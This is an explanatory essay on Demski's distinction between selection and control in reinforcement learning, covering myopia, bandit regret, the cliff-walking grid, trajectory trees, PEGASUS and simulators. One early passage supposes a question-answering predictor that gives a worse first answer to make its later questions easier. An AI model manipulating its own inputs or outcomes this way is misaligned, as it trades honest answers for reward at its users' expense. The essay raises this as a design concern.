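# Selection and control in reinforcement learning, and what a simulable environment changes

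## Reinforcement learning and the two problems

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. It has produced game-playing programs and walking robots. The term covers two problems that are easy to confuse. In a selection problem, many candidate ways of behaving can each be tried separately, and only the final choice counts. In a control problem, there is a single history, every action in it counts, and an action can change what is possible afterwards. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, drew this distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). Later that year he argued that assuming a simulable environment replaces a control problem with a selection problem. A simulable environment is one that researchers can copy or reset and run as often as they like without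 lasting consequences.

### Agents, rewards and episodes

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call whatever learns and makes decisions the agent, and everything outside it the environment. They count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. When a two-legged robot learns to walk, its motors, joints and sensors therefore belong to the environment, along with the floor, and the agent is only the program that sets the motor voltages.

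At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current state and picks an action. For a walking robot, the description might include the joint angles and the tilt of the trunk, and the action might be a voltage for each motor. One step later, the agent receives a reward and a new state. Researchers have made the reward for walking robots proportional to the forward motion in that step. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. A policy is fixed if experience does not change it, and a learning method is a procedure for changing the policy based on experience. Two robots can move identically for the first minute even if one follows a fixed policy and the other is still learning to walk.

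What the agent should maximize is the return, the total reward from some moment onward. If the interaction has a natural end, the return is a plain sum,

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T,

where T is the last step. A robot that hurls itself forward earns a large reward in that one step and then lies on the floor earning nothing, so a policy with a high return may look quite unlike one that grabs the largest immediate reward. Where there is no natural end the sum can grow without limit, and Sutton and Barto then usually weight later rewards down by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

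G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0, only the next reward matters, and the agent is called myopic. Values close to 1 make the agent more farsighted, but only up to a point. If the robot picks its voltages fifty times a second, a thousand steps take twenty seconds. With γ = 0.99, a centimetre of progress that far ahead counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a centimetre of progress now.

An episode is a stretch of interaction that counts as self-contained, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze. A reset then returns the environment to a starting state, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. For the robot, an episode might be one attempt to cross the laboratory, and the reset might be a technician standing it up again at the starting line. Whether the attempts are self-contained depends on what the technician restores. If a fall has worn an ankle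 joint and nobody replaces it, the next attempt begins with a slightly different robot.

Many tasks have no such breaks. Sutton and Barto call these continuing tasks, and one of their examples is a robot with a long life span. They also show that the same task can be treated as episodic or continuing. If a cart has to keep a hinged pole upright, each attempt can be an episode with a reward of +1 for every step without a fall, or the whole run can be one continuing task with a reward of −1 for each fall and future rewards discounted. In both versions, the pole returns to vertical after every failure, and this reset has to come from the apparatus because changing the formulation cannot provide it.

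### An optimizer that searches and one that steers

Demski explained his distinction in *Selection vs Control* through two prototypes. His prototype of selection is simulated annealing, a search method that constructs a candidate, such as one setting of all the weights in a neural network, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. Early on, it accepts some candidates worse than the current one to avoid getting stuck. After many rounds, it outputs a single choice.

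His prototype of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and actuators and must use its sensor readings to steer. It flies only one path, and full feedback on that path arrives too late to steer, although partial feedback along the way usually helps a great deal.

Selection and control differ in three ways. First, selection allows a separate trial of each option. Simulated annealing can construct and evaluate any candidate in its search space, though it may not have time to evaluate them all. In control, once a missile has veered left, its guidance system can't observe what veering right would have done. Second, each choice in control changes the choices that follow. A missile's turn determines which turns can still reach the target a second later, while a set of network weights is equally good whenever the search evaluates it, regardless of what it evaluated before. Third, only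 the final result matters in selection, so simulated annealing can spend most of its run on terrible candidates as long as the last one is good. In control, errors along the way also count, because they are part of the missile's flight and affect the rest of it.

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring an optimizer by the fraction of possible outcomes at least as good as the one it achieved, expressed in bits. If 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least that good, the optimizer scores ten bits. Demski was revising this measure. He argued that the space of possibilities is explicitly given for simulated annealing, whereas for the missile it consists of flights that never took place, and somebody has to decide which of them to include.

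The walking robot can pose either problem. An engineer who wants a good set of network weights, and who can test each set on an identical robot in an identical corridor, has a selection problem. A robot alone on a hillside faces a control problem, because it has to get down with the ankles it has. Demski observed that the two problems are often nested, since people usually build effective controllers by searching for them. One of his examples was a neural network that controls a robot but gets its training signal from a physics simulation. He thought reinforcement learning was especially prone to confusion between selection and control. The field grew out of the problem of an agent that learns while already receiving rewards, but practitioners very often use its methods to produce an effective agent, with little concern for how the method performs during training. Demski offered no formal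 definition, and he had doubts about every proposal he considered for drawing the line exactly.

Reinforcement-learning textbooks use the word "control" differently from Demski. They contrast it with prediction, which means estimating the return that a given policy will collect from each state (such an estimate is a value function). Control means finding a good policy. A textbook control method may run entirely in a simulator with millions of resets, which makes it very different from the missile. Demski took his term from the engineering discipline of control theory, and his usage is closer to that of engineers, who, as Sutton and Barto note, call the agent a "controller".

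### How the claim about simulators arose

The claim about simulators came up about four months after the post on selection and control, in *Partial Agency* (27 September 2019). Demski's main question there was why learning systems so often ignore some of the effects of their own behaviour. He called a system a full agent if it uses every channel of influence over what it is optimizing, and a partial agent if it leaves some unused. His main example of partial agency was myopia, the neglect of effects on later rewards or later episodes.

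Suppose a question-answering program could reduce its total error over two questions by giving a slightly worse answer to the first, which would make the second much easier. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current example, so it penalizes the worse answer. On the second question, it strengthens the weights that help answer an easy question, which need not be the weights that made the question easy. Demski thought that training would therefore tend to suppress this manipulation, and he was glad because a predictor that manipulates its own questions is undesirable.

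Reinforcement learning does better at looking ahead, because it explicitly tracks how an action affects later rewards. Demski nevertheless held that "learning is basically episodic", because a learner has to do roughly the same thing repeatedly and get feedback. Theorists guarantee this repetition by assuming an ergodic environment, in which the agent always gets back to earlier states, whatever mistakes it makes. Demski called this a soft episode boundary. Discounting creates another, because rewards far enough in the future (beyond the robot's twenty seconds, for example) matter so little that they might as well belong to a different episode. He knew of no learning setup that would encourage full agency, and he left open whether one exists.

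A commenter, Ofer, replied that evolutionary algorithms might do it. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidates, discards those that score badly and replaces them with altered copies of those that score well. Ofer suggested that, in a long enough run, a parameter value that reduces errors in future rounds should be more likely to survive into the final model than one that reduces the present error but makes later errors much worse. Demski doubted that the effect would last, because the useful value could mutate away towards the end. He also asked how anyone would apply evolution to a robot that has to learn as it interacts with its environment, without resets.

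Ofer had two answers. The first was to train a model of the environment on the data collected so far and run the evolution inside the model, setting aside the requirement to learn on the spot. The second was to use only environments that can be simulated, as OpenAI had done in experiments it reported in 2017. Demski thought both answers assumed too much. He wrote that a simulable environment lets one optimize perfectly from outside it, and that full agency follows. He accepted that result, but he had been asking about a learner that cannot optimize from outside its environment. He added that evolution is a selection algorithm and applies only indirectly to control problems.

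Another commenter on *Partial Agency* described the limiting case, a hypothetical procedure that runs outside the universe. It simulates the whole of history with the agent acting in it, computes the reward, uses the result to improve the agent, and repeats until no further improvement is possible. The resulting agent would not be myopic at all, because its score reflects everything its behaviour brought about. The commenter added that this procedure is not available when the learning process is itself part of the environment. The learner then has to work from fragments of a history, which will not capture some effects of its behaviour. Demski roughly agreed with this account of full agency but disagreed about why learners fall short of it.

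On 19 October he published a follow-up post in which he tried to define myopia. One of his definitions uses Pareto improvements, changes that make something better and nothing worse. Suppose the robot has two ways of setting down its left foot that yield the same forward motion in this step, but one leaves it better balanced for the next. Choosing that one is a Pareto improvement across time. A learner that judges each step only by that step's reward has no incentive to find it, but an ordinary reinforcement learner would. Even the ordinary learner could miss a gait that reduces wear on the robot's ankle and so helps tomorrow's attempts, if its designers treat every attempt as a separate episode.

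Demski conjectured that no learning system can be set up so that it eventually learns to take all such improvements. He presented this as a sketch, without saying precisely what "learning to take" them would mean, and supported it by analogy with mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to construct incentives, where impossibility results are common. He also gave a reason to doubt the conjecture: systems that can modify themselves have some tendency to make their own behaviour more consistent over time, which might move them towards full agency without much help from the training procedure.

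Ofer again answered with evolutionary algorithms, this time with a more definite argument. At any point in training, a model that takes one more of the available improvements should outperform an otherwise equal model in later fitness evaluations. Given enough time, the population should therefore produce models that take them all.

Demski accepted that any global optimization technique will find the best candidate under a fixed evaluation function if it runs for long enough. But he replied that assuming a simulable environment "fundamentally changes the problem from a control problem to a selection problem", and that this kind of mistake had led him to draw the distinction. He asked how Ofer would apply evolution to online learning, where performance counts during learning, and to environments without episodes. He allowed that this might be possible, but said Ofer's argument would no longer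 apply, because in those settings one cannot think directly in terms of climbing a fitness landscape.

Ofer responded by proposing to select for agents that learn. In November he withdrew his original argument about evolution, after Demski pointed out that a member of a population that makes the next round easier makes it easier for every member, and so gains no advantage over the rest. The withdrawal did not affect the remark about simulators, which concerns what kind of problem an evolutionary algorithm is solving and would hold even if evolution did favour foresight.

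The robot has the same body, the same reward and the same floor to cross with or without a simulator. Demski claimed that a simulator nevertheless replaces the robot's problem with a different one, rather than making the original problem easier.

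## What separates selection from control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski took the differences between simulated annealing and the missile one at a time and asked whether any of them could define the distinction between selection and control. He kept finding familiar systems that these definitions would misclassify.

Demski was replying to a 2019 essay on mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that do some optimizing of their own. Under the essay's definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through a set of options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap fails this test because it only does the job its designers optimized it for. Demski accepted that, but a thermostat and a plant fail the test too, and so, he thought, does a guided missile that computes its course from formulas. A plant achieves complicated goals in complicated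 surroundings, and Demski wanted a notion of optimization that included it.

### The criteria and their counterexamples

One proposed criterion was perfect feedback, which simulated annealing gets on everything it tries and the missile does not get in time. Demski thought this was right at the extremes. As each evaluation takes more resources, a search can make fewer of them, and in the limit it has to propose a single untested candidate, which is a pure control problem. When evaluations take almost no resources, a program can check every candidate and output the best. The criterion fails between these extremes. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each adjustment from a small sample of the data, so its feedback is noisy, and a chess program can only approximate the value of a move, yet Demski put both firmly on the selection side. Conversely, a thermostat with a perfect sensor gets perfect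 feedback but is still a controller.

A commenter objected that Demski had made control sound like an inferior fallback for when search is impractical. Heating a hot tub from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit, for example, doesn't require comparing heating schedules, because control theory already says to leave the heater on while the water is too cold. The commenter held that people search when they do not yet know how their inputs affect the outcome. Demski replied that search works best with a good model of the situation, as in chess, where the rules are fully known and nothing is hidden. Having good information therefore does not distinguish selection from control.

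Another proposed criterion was that in selection, present choices do not change the options available later. The counterexample is the multi-armed bandit, a gambling machine with several arms, each with its own average payout that the player does not know. The player chooses which arm to pull each time. Pulling an arm does not change any of the arms, so by this criterion the bandit is a selection problem. But Demski classed it as control, because the player really receives every payoff and so has to weigh trying uncertain arms against staying with the best one so far.

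This led Demski to contrast offline algorithms, which only have to produce a good final result, with online ones, which have to perform well throughout. An engineer can run gradient descent offline for millions of iterations before it produces anything useful, but would hesitate to run it on a live website. Gradient descent can make performance much worse for a while before improving it, and users of the site would encounter every intermediate version. An online algorithm also has to cope with conditions that change while it runs. Demski called this the best definition so far, but he also had a counterexample. He considered natural selection obviously a selection process, yet it looks much more like an online algorithm than an offline one.

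Several readers rejected that counterexample. They pointed out that natural selection gets poor feedback, builds each generation on the last, cannot go back, and has no final output apart from the process itself. They thought it belonged with control, or was at least a bad example of selection. If they are right, the offline-online criterion has no counterexample left. The remaining objection is Demski's feeling that the criterion misses something, and that the real difference is closer to the one between map and territory.

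### Two kinds of analysis

Demski's last candidate contrasted internal structure with outside performance. Calling something a selection process means that it internally tries and evaluates options, while calling it a controller describes how well it does its job, whatever happens inside.

A single system can be both a selector and a controller. Demski's example was a chess program. It is a controller because it has to play each game well and cannot take a move back. It is also a selector because it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities and evaluating each one separately. Its success as a selector depends on finding moves that score highly in its own model of the game, while its success as a controller depends on winning. If the model is wrong, it can find high-scoring moves and still lose. Similarly, a walking robot that plans with a faulty model of the floor may find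 the best plan in the model and then fall over.

Selection can also contain control. Choosing which candidate to test next is a small control problem, because a search cannot recover the processing time each test uses. Some search methods keep a model of how scores vary across the candidates, and when tests take a lot of processing time, it can be worth planning them in advance, as a scientist plans a series of experiments.

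Demski therefore suggested that selection and control might be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. An analyst can look at a learning algorithm from outside and ask how its one output performs in the real world, or look at a controller from inside and try to find its beliefs, goals and plans. Some systems mostly suit one kind of analysis, while both are useful for a chess program. He ended the post "still somewhat confused" about this.

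A co-author of the mesa-optimizer essay liked this suggestion and explained why the essay had concentrated on search. Given a very unusual input, a system that searches will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller may stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument. A definition based purely on behaviour would be better, since behaviour causes the damage, but the co-authors had not found one.

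A reviewer of *Selection vs Control* questioned more generally how much a system's internal structure reveals about its behaviour. A robot built around one strategy can in principle emulate a robot built around another, much as one general-purpose computer can run programs written for a different one. The reviewer found the distinction useful for widening the range of systems people think about, but not for predicting what a given system will do. This is a good reason not to classify machines by their internal structure. It does little to weaken Demski's later claim about simulators, which requires only that problems differ in whether an agent may retry and whether its errors count.

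Another reviewer dropped the term "control" and distinguished internal from external optimization instead. Internal optimization is search, and external optimization is any process that reliably moves the world towards some outcome, whether or not it involves search. The reviewer believed that every internal optimizer is also an external one. A critic replied that this fails whenever a program's model of the world is wrong, because the program can keep finding plans that work very well in the model but achieve nothing in the world.

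The same critic proposed dividing the cases by where the search takes place. Someone looking for the heaviest rock in a pile that does not exceed a reference weight can compare the actual rocks on a balance, keeping the best one so far, which is a search in the territory. They can also weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on the numbers, which is a search in a map. This division resolves the problem with natural selection, which works on living organisms and so belongs to the territory. But it does not match the distinction that matters for simulators, which is whether failures can be discarded, because an engineer with a supply of identical robots is searching in the territory and can still discard every failure.

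The discussion continued in May 2026, when readers of LessWrong, the forum where Demski had published his post, were debating *Optimisation*, which separates behaviour guided by predictions from behaviour shaped by selection. Bacteria that develop resistance to an antibiotic are an example of selection, while a hacker looking for a way into a secure system is guided by predictions. *Optimisation* warns that products of selection often generalize badly to new conditions, so people who credit them with foresight will expect too much of them.

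A commenter connected the post with Demski's and asked whether prediction is a kind of internal selection among hypotheses. Another doubted that gradient descent, which the post lists as selective, involves selection, since it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. A third answered that one can see it as choosing among possible small steps from the current weights. Readers disagreed about how to classify the most common training method in machine learning, so a definition based on inner workings is unlikely to settle what kind of problem a simulator poses.

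### One machine, two scores

Bandits allow an exact version of the offline-online criterion. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) studies a player who pulls arms n times and then recommends one. Let μ(i) be the average payoff of arm i and μ* that of the best arm. If the player pulls arms I₁, …, Iₙ in order and then recommends arm J, we can measure the shortfall in two ways.

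Simple regret: r = μ* − μ(J)

Cumulative regret: R = (μ* − μ(I₁)) + (μ* − μ(I₂)) + … + (μ* − μ(Iₙ))

Simple regret is how much worse the recommended arm is than the best one, regardless of what happened during the trials. Cumulative regret adds up the expected loss on every pull. Keeping simple regret low is a selection problem, while keeping cumulative regret low is the control problem that Demski saw in the bandit.

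Suppose a machine has two arms, one that pays a coin with probability 0.5 and one that pays a coin with probability 0.6, and the player does not know which is which. The player pulls each arm 1,000 times and then recommends the one that paid more often. The expected winnings are 500 + 600 = 1,100 coins. Pulling the better arm 2,000 times would have won 1,200 on average, so the cumulative regret is 100 coins.

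The recommendation, however, is almost certainly right. Bubeck and colleagues proved that after m pulls of each arm, the probability of recommending an arm that is worse by Δ is at most e^(−mΔ²). Here that bound is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The expected simple regret is at most a tenth of that, less than 0.000005 coins per pull. If the machine is a program on the player's computer and the coins are imaginary, the 100 lost coins do not matter, and the trials require only the computation for 2,000 pulls.

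A player who keeps the coins should stop experimenting much sooner. Suppose this player pulls each arm 100 times and then uses the other 1,800 pulls on whichever did better. The trials cost 10 coins. About 8 per cent of the time, the player then settles on the wrong arm and loses another 180 coins, which adds about 14 coins to the average loss. The expected loss falls from 100 coins to about 24, but the player is more likely to end up with the wrong arm.

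The selection problem and the control problem have the same arms and payoffs. They differ in whether losses during the trials count against the player.

Bubeck and colleagues illustrated this with medicine and cosmetics. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the patients being treated need a cure themselves, so every wrong treatment counts. A company developing a face cream can test several formulas before it sells anything, and it cares about the quality of the final product. This example also shows that selection does not require a computer, since the company tests the creams on real skin.

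The researchers, however, were motivated by simulation. Go-playing programs of the time explored possible sequences of moves with methods designed for low cumulative regret. Simulating a bad move takes the same computing time as simulating a good one, so cumulative regret did not seem the right basis for those methods, which led the researchers to define simple regret.

### Why careful play leaves a worse recommendation

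Up to a point, a single method can keep both simple and cumulative regret low. If the player recommends an arm at random, choosing each with probability proportional to how often it was pulled, the expected simple regret equals the expected cumulative regret divided by n, the number of pulls. A player with low cumulative regret will therefore make a fairly good recommendation.

The main theorem of Bubeck and colleagues limits how good it can be. It concerns machines with at least three arms, each paying either one coin or nothing, so it does not cover the two-armed machine above. Take any method whose expected cumulative regret after n pulls is at most a constant times ε(n) on every such machine, where ε is some function of n and the constant may differ between machines. Then for any set of arms with distinct payoff probabilities below 1, there is at least one order of the arms in which

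expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) · e^(−D·ε(n)).

Here Δ is the gap between the two best arms, and D is a constant that depends on the arms. The smaller the regret a method guarantees during the trials, the higher this lower bound on the error of its final recommendation, whatever recommendation rule it uses.

The floor exists because a method with low cumulative regret has to abandon bad arms quickly, and the best arm sometimes looks like a bad one. Suppose the best arm pays with probability 0.6. The chance that its first ten pulls all fail is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. On a second machine where this arm never pays, the method must stop pulling it after a few failures to keep regret low. The two machines look identical as long as the arm keeps failing, so the method will also stop early on the first machine and may never correct the mistake. A method that pulls every arm 1,000 times hardly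 runs this risk, since the chance that the best arm fails every time is roughly 1 in 10³⁹⁸.

The proof then supposes that the worst arm has also returned no reward, so a method can tell the best arm from the worst only by position. It might still recommend the best arm by luck, for example because it favours the arm on the left, but it would then recommend the worst arm if the two were swapped. This is why the theorem guarantees the floor only for some order of the arms, and it is also where the factor of one half comes from.

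Simple regret eventually shrinks much faster with equal pulls of every arm than with UCB, a standard bandit method. UCB always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far plus an allowance for uncertainty, which shrinks as the arm gets more pulls. Its cumulative regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls, n, the best possible rate. Putting ε(n) = ln n into the theorem gives a floor on simple regret proportional to n^(−D), so doubling n divides the floor by a fixed number. With equal pulls, the upper bound on simple regret shrinks exponentially, so doubling n squares the exponential factor, turning 1 in 1,000 into 1 in a million.

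The researchers cautioned that the theorem describes what happens for very large n. In their simulations, with 20 arms and 10,000 runs, UCB made better recommendations than equal pulling at moderate values of n. Equal pulling gives each arm only a twentieth of the trials, while UCB soon concentrates on the best few. The researchers never saw equal pulling overtake UCB, because by the time it does, the simple regret is usually too small for the computer to represent. When trials are limited, selection can therefore benefit from concentrating them on promising arms, as control does. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, describes Successive Rejects, a method built for selection that also concentrates its trials. It works in phases and drops the weakest arm at the end of each, which leaves more trials for telling the close contenders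 apart.

Later work confirmed the conflict. According to *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification* (2024), Degenne and colleagues showed in 2019 that using an optimal method to find the best arm, then pulling only that arm, cannot achieve the lowest possible cumulative regret. *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret* (2024) considers a player who must identify the best arm with a given confidence while losing as little as possible. It explains that identifying the best arm requires comparing it with its rivals. Keeping losses low means rarely pulling the rivals, but extra pulls of the best arm provide less and less information, so the player needs many more of them to reach the required confidence.

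The conflict is greater when the most informative actions also have low rewards. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) shows that for certain problems, no method can both find a near-optimal action in the fewest possible trials and bring its average loss per trial down to zero over time. This holds even when the rewards have no noise, because the fastest method has to spend many trials on these informative but low-reward actions.

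There is a continuous range between the two extremes. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) looks for the method that minimizes the sum of the regret and c times the experiment's length. When c is close to zero, the best method keeps regret as low as possible and takes as long as it needs. When c is very large, it finishes as fast as possible and accepts the losses. Each value of c in between gives a different compromise, and none can be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other.

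The two aims agree on the coarser question of whether losses can be brought to zero. Bubeck and colleagues proved that if some method can bring simple regret to zero across a family of bandit problems, another method can bring the average loss per pull to zero across the same family. The second method follows the latest recommendation once after the first exploratory pull, twice after the second, three times after the third, and so on. By the 10,000th pull, it has made only about 140 exploratory pulls. In a bandit, then, a good solution to selection yields a tolerable solution to control, and the difference between them is how much the player loses along the way. The construction relies on the arms staying unchanged, so that an exploratory pull results in at most one bad payoff.

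### Walking along a cliff

In an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, actions also change the agent's situation. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid to get from a start square to a goal square, with a cliff along the straight line between them. Each step gives a reward of −1. A step over the edge gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The agent usually takes the action that looks best, but with probability 0.1 it picks a direction at random to explore.

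Sutton and Barto compared two learning methods on this grid. Q-learning estimates what each action is worth if the agent behaves optimally from then on, while Sarsa estimates what it is worth if the agent keeps behaving as it does now, random steps included. Q-learning found the best path, which runs along the edge of the cliff, and Sarsa found a longer path through the upper part of the grid. But after the early phase of the 500 plotted episodes, Q-learning earned less reward per episode than Sarsa because its agent kept falling off the cliff.

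In the book's example, a random step is equally likely to go in each of the four directions, so an agent on the edge steps over it about once in 40 steps. Each fall loses 100 points, which adds an average penalty of 2.5 points to every step along the edge, on top of the usual 1. Walking one row further from the cliff adds only two steps to the whole trip. The detour is therefore worth taking while the agent explores, but it only lengthens the trip once exploring stops. Sutton and Barto noted that both methods would end up with the best path if the rate of random steps gradually fell.

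Q-learning gives the better path for an engineer who wants to copy it into a finished robot that takes no random steps. If falls during training count, Sarsa is the better method, even though the grid, the rewards and the rate of exploration are the same. Even then, each fall carries only a fixed penalty, because the grid always puts the agent back at the start.

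## How a simulator turns control into selection

When the agent on the cliff grid falls, it goes back to the start and loses a fixed number of points. A simulator handles every failure this way, so an engineer can score each policy as a whole.

For the walking robot, the engineer chooses one policy, such as one choice of all the weights in the network that sets the voltages, and keeps it fixed. The simulated robot walks from the starting line until the episode ends, and the engineer records the return. The engineer then resets the robot and runs the same policy again. The second return will usually differ from the first because the simulator includes chance events such as slips. After m runs, the engineer averages the returns and repeats this with the next policy. At the end, the engineer keeps the policy with the highest average.

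Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π from the starting line. If the recorded returns are G₁, …, G_m, the average

Ĵ(π) = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_m) / m

is an estimate of J(π). J is a fitness function, which gives each whole policy one number. The engineer can compare these numbers without working out which step earned which reward.

The robot on the hillside has no such function. It collects a single return, which depends on every change it made to its policy on the way down. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), Demski described this as part of the gap between selection and control. Unlike an online learner, an offline learner has a function to optimize, because it can measure the total reward of one fixed design and then try others.

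### How many runs a score takes

Suppose that every return lies between 0 and 1 and that the runs are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, then gives

P(|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

This covers one policy. Among a million policies, a few mediocre ones may happen to get very lucky runs, and the engineer might pick one of them. The probability that at least one average is off by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most 2|Π|e^(−2mε²), where |Π| is the number of policies. To keep this below δ, the engineer needs

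m ≥ ln(2|Π|/δ) / (2ε²).

For a million policies, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 17.504. Dividing by 0.005 gives 3,501 runs per policy. With probability at least 95 per cent, all million averages are then simultaneously within 0.05 of their true values. A single policy needs 738 runs for the same accuracy, so evaluating a million policies multiplies the runs per policy by less than five. A billion policies would need 4,883 runs each. Halving ε to 0.025 has a larger effect, raising the runs per policy for a million policies from 3,501 to 14,004.

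The policy with the highest average may not be the best, but it falls short of the best by at most 0.1, because its average is at most 0.05 too high and the best policy's average is at most 0.05 too low. Theorists still use this argument. In *Closing the Log Gap* (2026), the last step of a proof about learning in episodes is to run each of several candidate policies in fresh episodes and keep the one with the highest average. The episodes have to be fresh because a candidate may look good on the data that produced it just by fitting chance patterns in that data.

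The million policies need about 3.5 billion runs in total. If each run lasts twenty seconds, a physical robot would have to walk for about 2,200 years. A simulator needs only computation, and it can run faster than real time and in many copies at once.

### Runs that every policy can share

A network's weights are real numbers, so the class of policies is usually infinite and the formula gives no finite number of runs. Testing each policy separately is also wasteful. One labelled photograph tests every candidate image classifier, but we learn little about one walking policy from a run of another, because the two soon choose different actions and reach different states.

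Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, found a way to record simulated experience so that it could be used to evaluate every policy. They assumed a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. If there are two actions, their procedure tries both from the starting state, then both from each of the two next states, and so on to a depth of H steps. The record is called a trajectory tree. A deterministic policy picks one branch at each node, so it follows a single path through the tree, and the rewards along that path add up to its return. The policy's score is its average return over m trees.

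For any one policy, the returns on different trees are independent, as they are in separate runs. The same calculation therefore applies, and 3,501 trees are enough to score all million policies. If episodes last ten steps, one tree takes 2,046 calls to the simulator and the whole set takes about 7.2 million, compared with 35 billion for separate runs. Each extra step roughly doubles the size of the tree, so for episodes of 24 steps or more, the trees take more calls than separate runs.

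Trees also make infinite classes manageable. Two policies can get different scores only if they choose different actions at some node, and m trees have only about m·2^H nodes. An infinite class can therefore behave in only finitely many ways on them. That number could still be far too large, so Kearns and colleagues also limited the flexibility of the class. They measured it by the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of the two actions. If each policy compares a weighted sum of the current observations with a threshold, d is simply the number of adjustable parameters. For deterministic policies, the number of trees they needed was at most a constant times

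(V/ε)² · (H·d + ln(1/δ)),

where V is a bound on the size of the return. The size of the environment does not appear. A robot in a simulated city needs no more trees than one in a simulated corridor, as long as the class of policies, the horizon and the range of returns are the same.

The simulator may also track things that the policy never observes. Kearns and colleagues gave the example of an elevator simulator that records how many riders are waiting on each floor and for how long. The engineer can use all of this to compute the score, but the controller has to decide from the call buttons alone.

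The main drawback is the size of the trees. A robot that picks its voltages fifty times a second takes 1,000 steps in twenty seconds of walking, and a full tree for that walk would have more than 10³⁰⁰ nodes. Kearns and colleagues suggested building only the branches that the search reaches. If the search tests one deterministic policy at a time, each test needs just one path per tree, and the work grows in proportion to H. *Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments* describes another way to share experience, in which every recorded run counts towards the score of every policy, with a weight that depends on how likely that policy was to produce the run.

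### Fixing the random numbers

A noisy score is awkward to optimize. If the engineer changes one weight slightly and the average rises, the gait may have improved, or the robot may have slipped less often by chance. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) removed this uncertainty by fixing the random numbers in advance.

Simulators usually generate chance events from random numbers. If a foot slips with probability 0.1, the program can draw a number p between 0 and 1 at each step and make the foot slip whenever p is at most 0.1. Ng and Jordan moved the drawing outside the simulator, so that the next state became a definite function of the state, the action and the number:

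s′ = g(s, a, p).

Before any run begins, the engineer writes down a list p₁, p₂, …, p_H. A starting state together with such a list is a scenario. One scenario might contain low numbers at steps 7 and 31, so that a slip occurs at both steps for every policy tested on it.

A policy's score is its average return over m scenarios. Running a deterministic policy again on the same scenarios gives exactly the same score, so the score is an ordinary function of the policy's weights, and an engineer can try to maximize it with any standard method, such as hill climbing. Ng and Jordan showed that a scenario's list of random numbers can be treated as a hidden part of the state. Every policy keeps the same expected return, and only the choice of starting scenario is left to chance. A scenario also determines what would happen on every branch of a trajectory tree without anyone having to build the branches,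 so the simulated experience needed for accurate scores grows polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially.

Ng and Jordan first tried the method on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent lost a point at every step until it reached the far corner, and 20 per cent of the time it moved in a random direction. It observed only which neighbouring squares were walls. With eight possible observations and four actions, there were 4⁸ = 65,536 policies, few enough to test every one on the same scenarios. A few scenarios were enough to find good policies, and with more the results approached the best in the class.

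Ng and Jordan's second test used another group's bicycle simulator, in which the rider must reach a goal one kilometre away. The policy controls the force on the handlebars and the rider's lean, and the bicycle falls if it tilts more than 12 degrees. They used 30 scenarios of 500 steps each, with extra reward for progress towards the goal. They ran the search ten times and tested each policy on 50 rides. The longest of the 500 rides was about 1.07 kilometres. The group that built the simulator had reported rides of about 7 kilometres, because its policies wandered. Its single best reported ride was 1.7 kilometres.

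Reusing the same random numbers carries a risk, which Ng and Jordan demonstrated with a problem where the action makes no difference. Whatever the agent does, it is equally likely to win or lose a point. Now suppose the simulator uses a different rule for each action to turn a random number between 0 and 1 into an outcome. One action loses on numbers below 0.5, another loses on numbers above 0.5, and every other combination of intervals covering half the range also has its own action. With 30 scenarios, a typical action has about a 1 in 1.07 billion chance of winning in all of them. But with infinitely many actions, some action wins in all 30, and the search will choose it and report a score of 1, although its true value is 0.

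Adding scenarios doesn't solve this problem, because for any finite number of scenarios there is another action that fits them all. The simulator can avoid it by using the same rule for every action when it turns random numbers into outcomes. Ng and Jordan's guarantee for infinite sets of actions therefore requires the simulator and the policies together to be simple enough in how they turn random numbers into outcomes. On the small grid, deliberately scrambling the random numbers made the results slightly worse, as Ng and Jordan had predicted.

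The method also needs to replay the same random events, which a reset alone doesn't allow. A technician can return a real robot to the starting line but can't reproduce the same gust of wind. Ng and Jordan noted that a physical system with resets does not readily provide the function g, whereas most computer simulators already contain it.

### Two doors

Besides making searches faster and scores cleaner, a simulator can make it possible to guarantee a good result where no learner could do so without one. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) gives an example in which the agent's first output determines whether it receives a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever.

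An agent faces two doors. Behind one, it receives a reward of 1 at every step for the rest of its existence, and behind the other it receives nothing. Once it goes through a door, it can't come back to try the other. The reward is behind the left door in one possible world and behind the right door in the other, and nothing the agent can observe beforehand distinguishes the two worlds.

Let q be the probability that a learner chooses the left door. Because it has observed nothing that depends on the world, q is the same in both. Over 1,000 steps, its expected loss compared with the right choice is

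1,000(1 − q) if the left door pays, and 1,000q if the right door pays.
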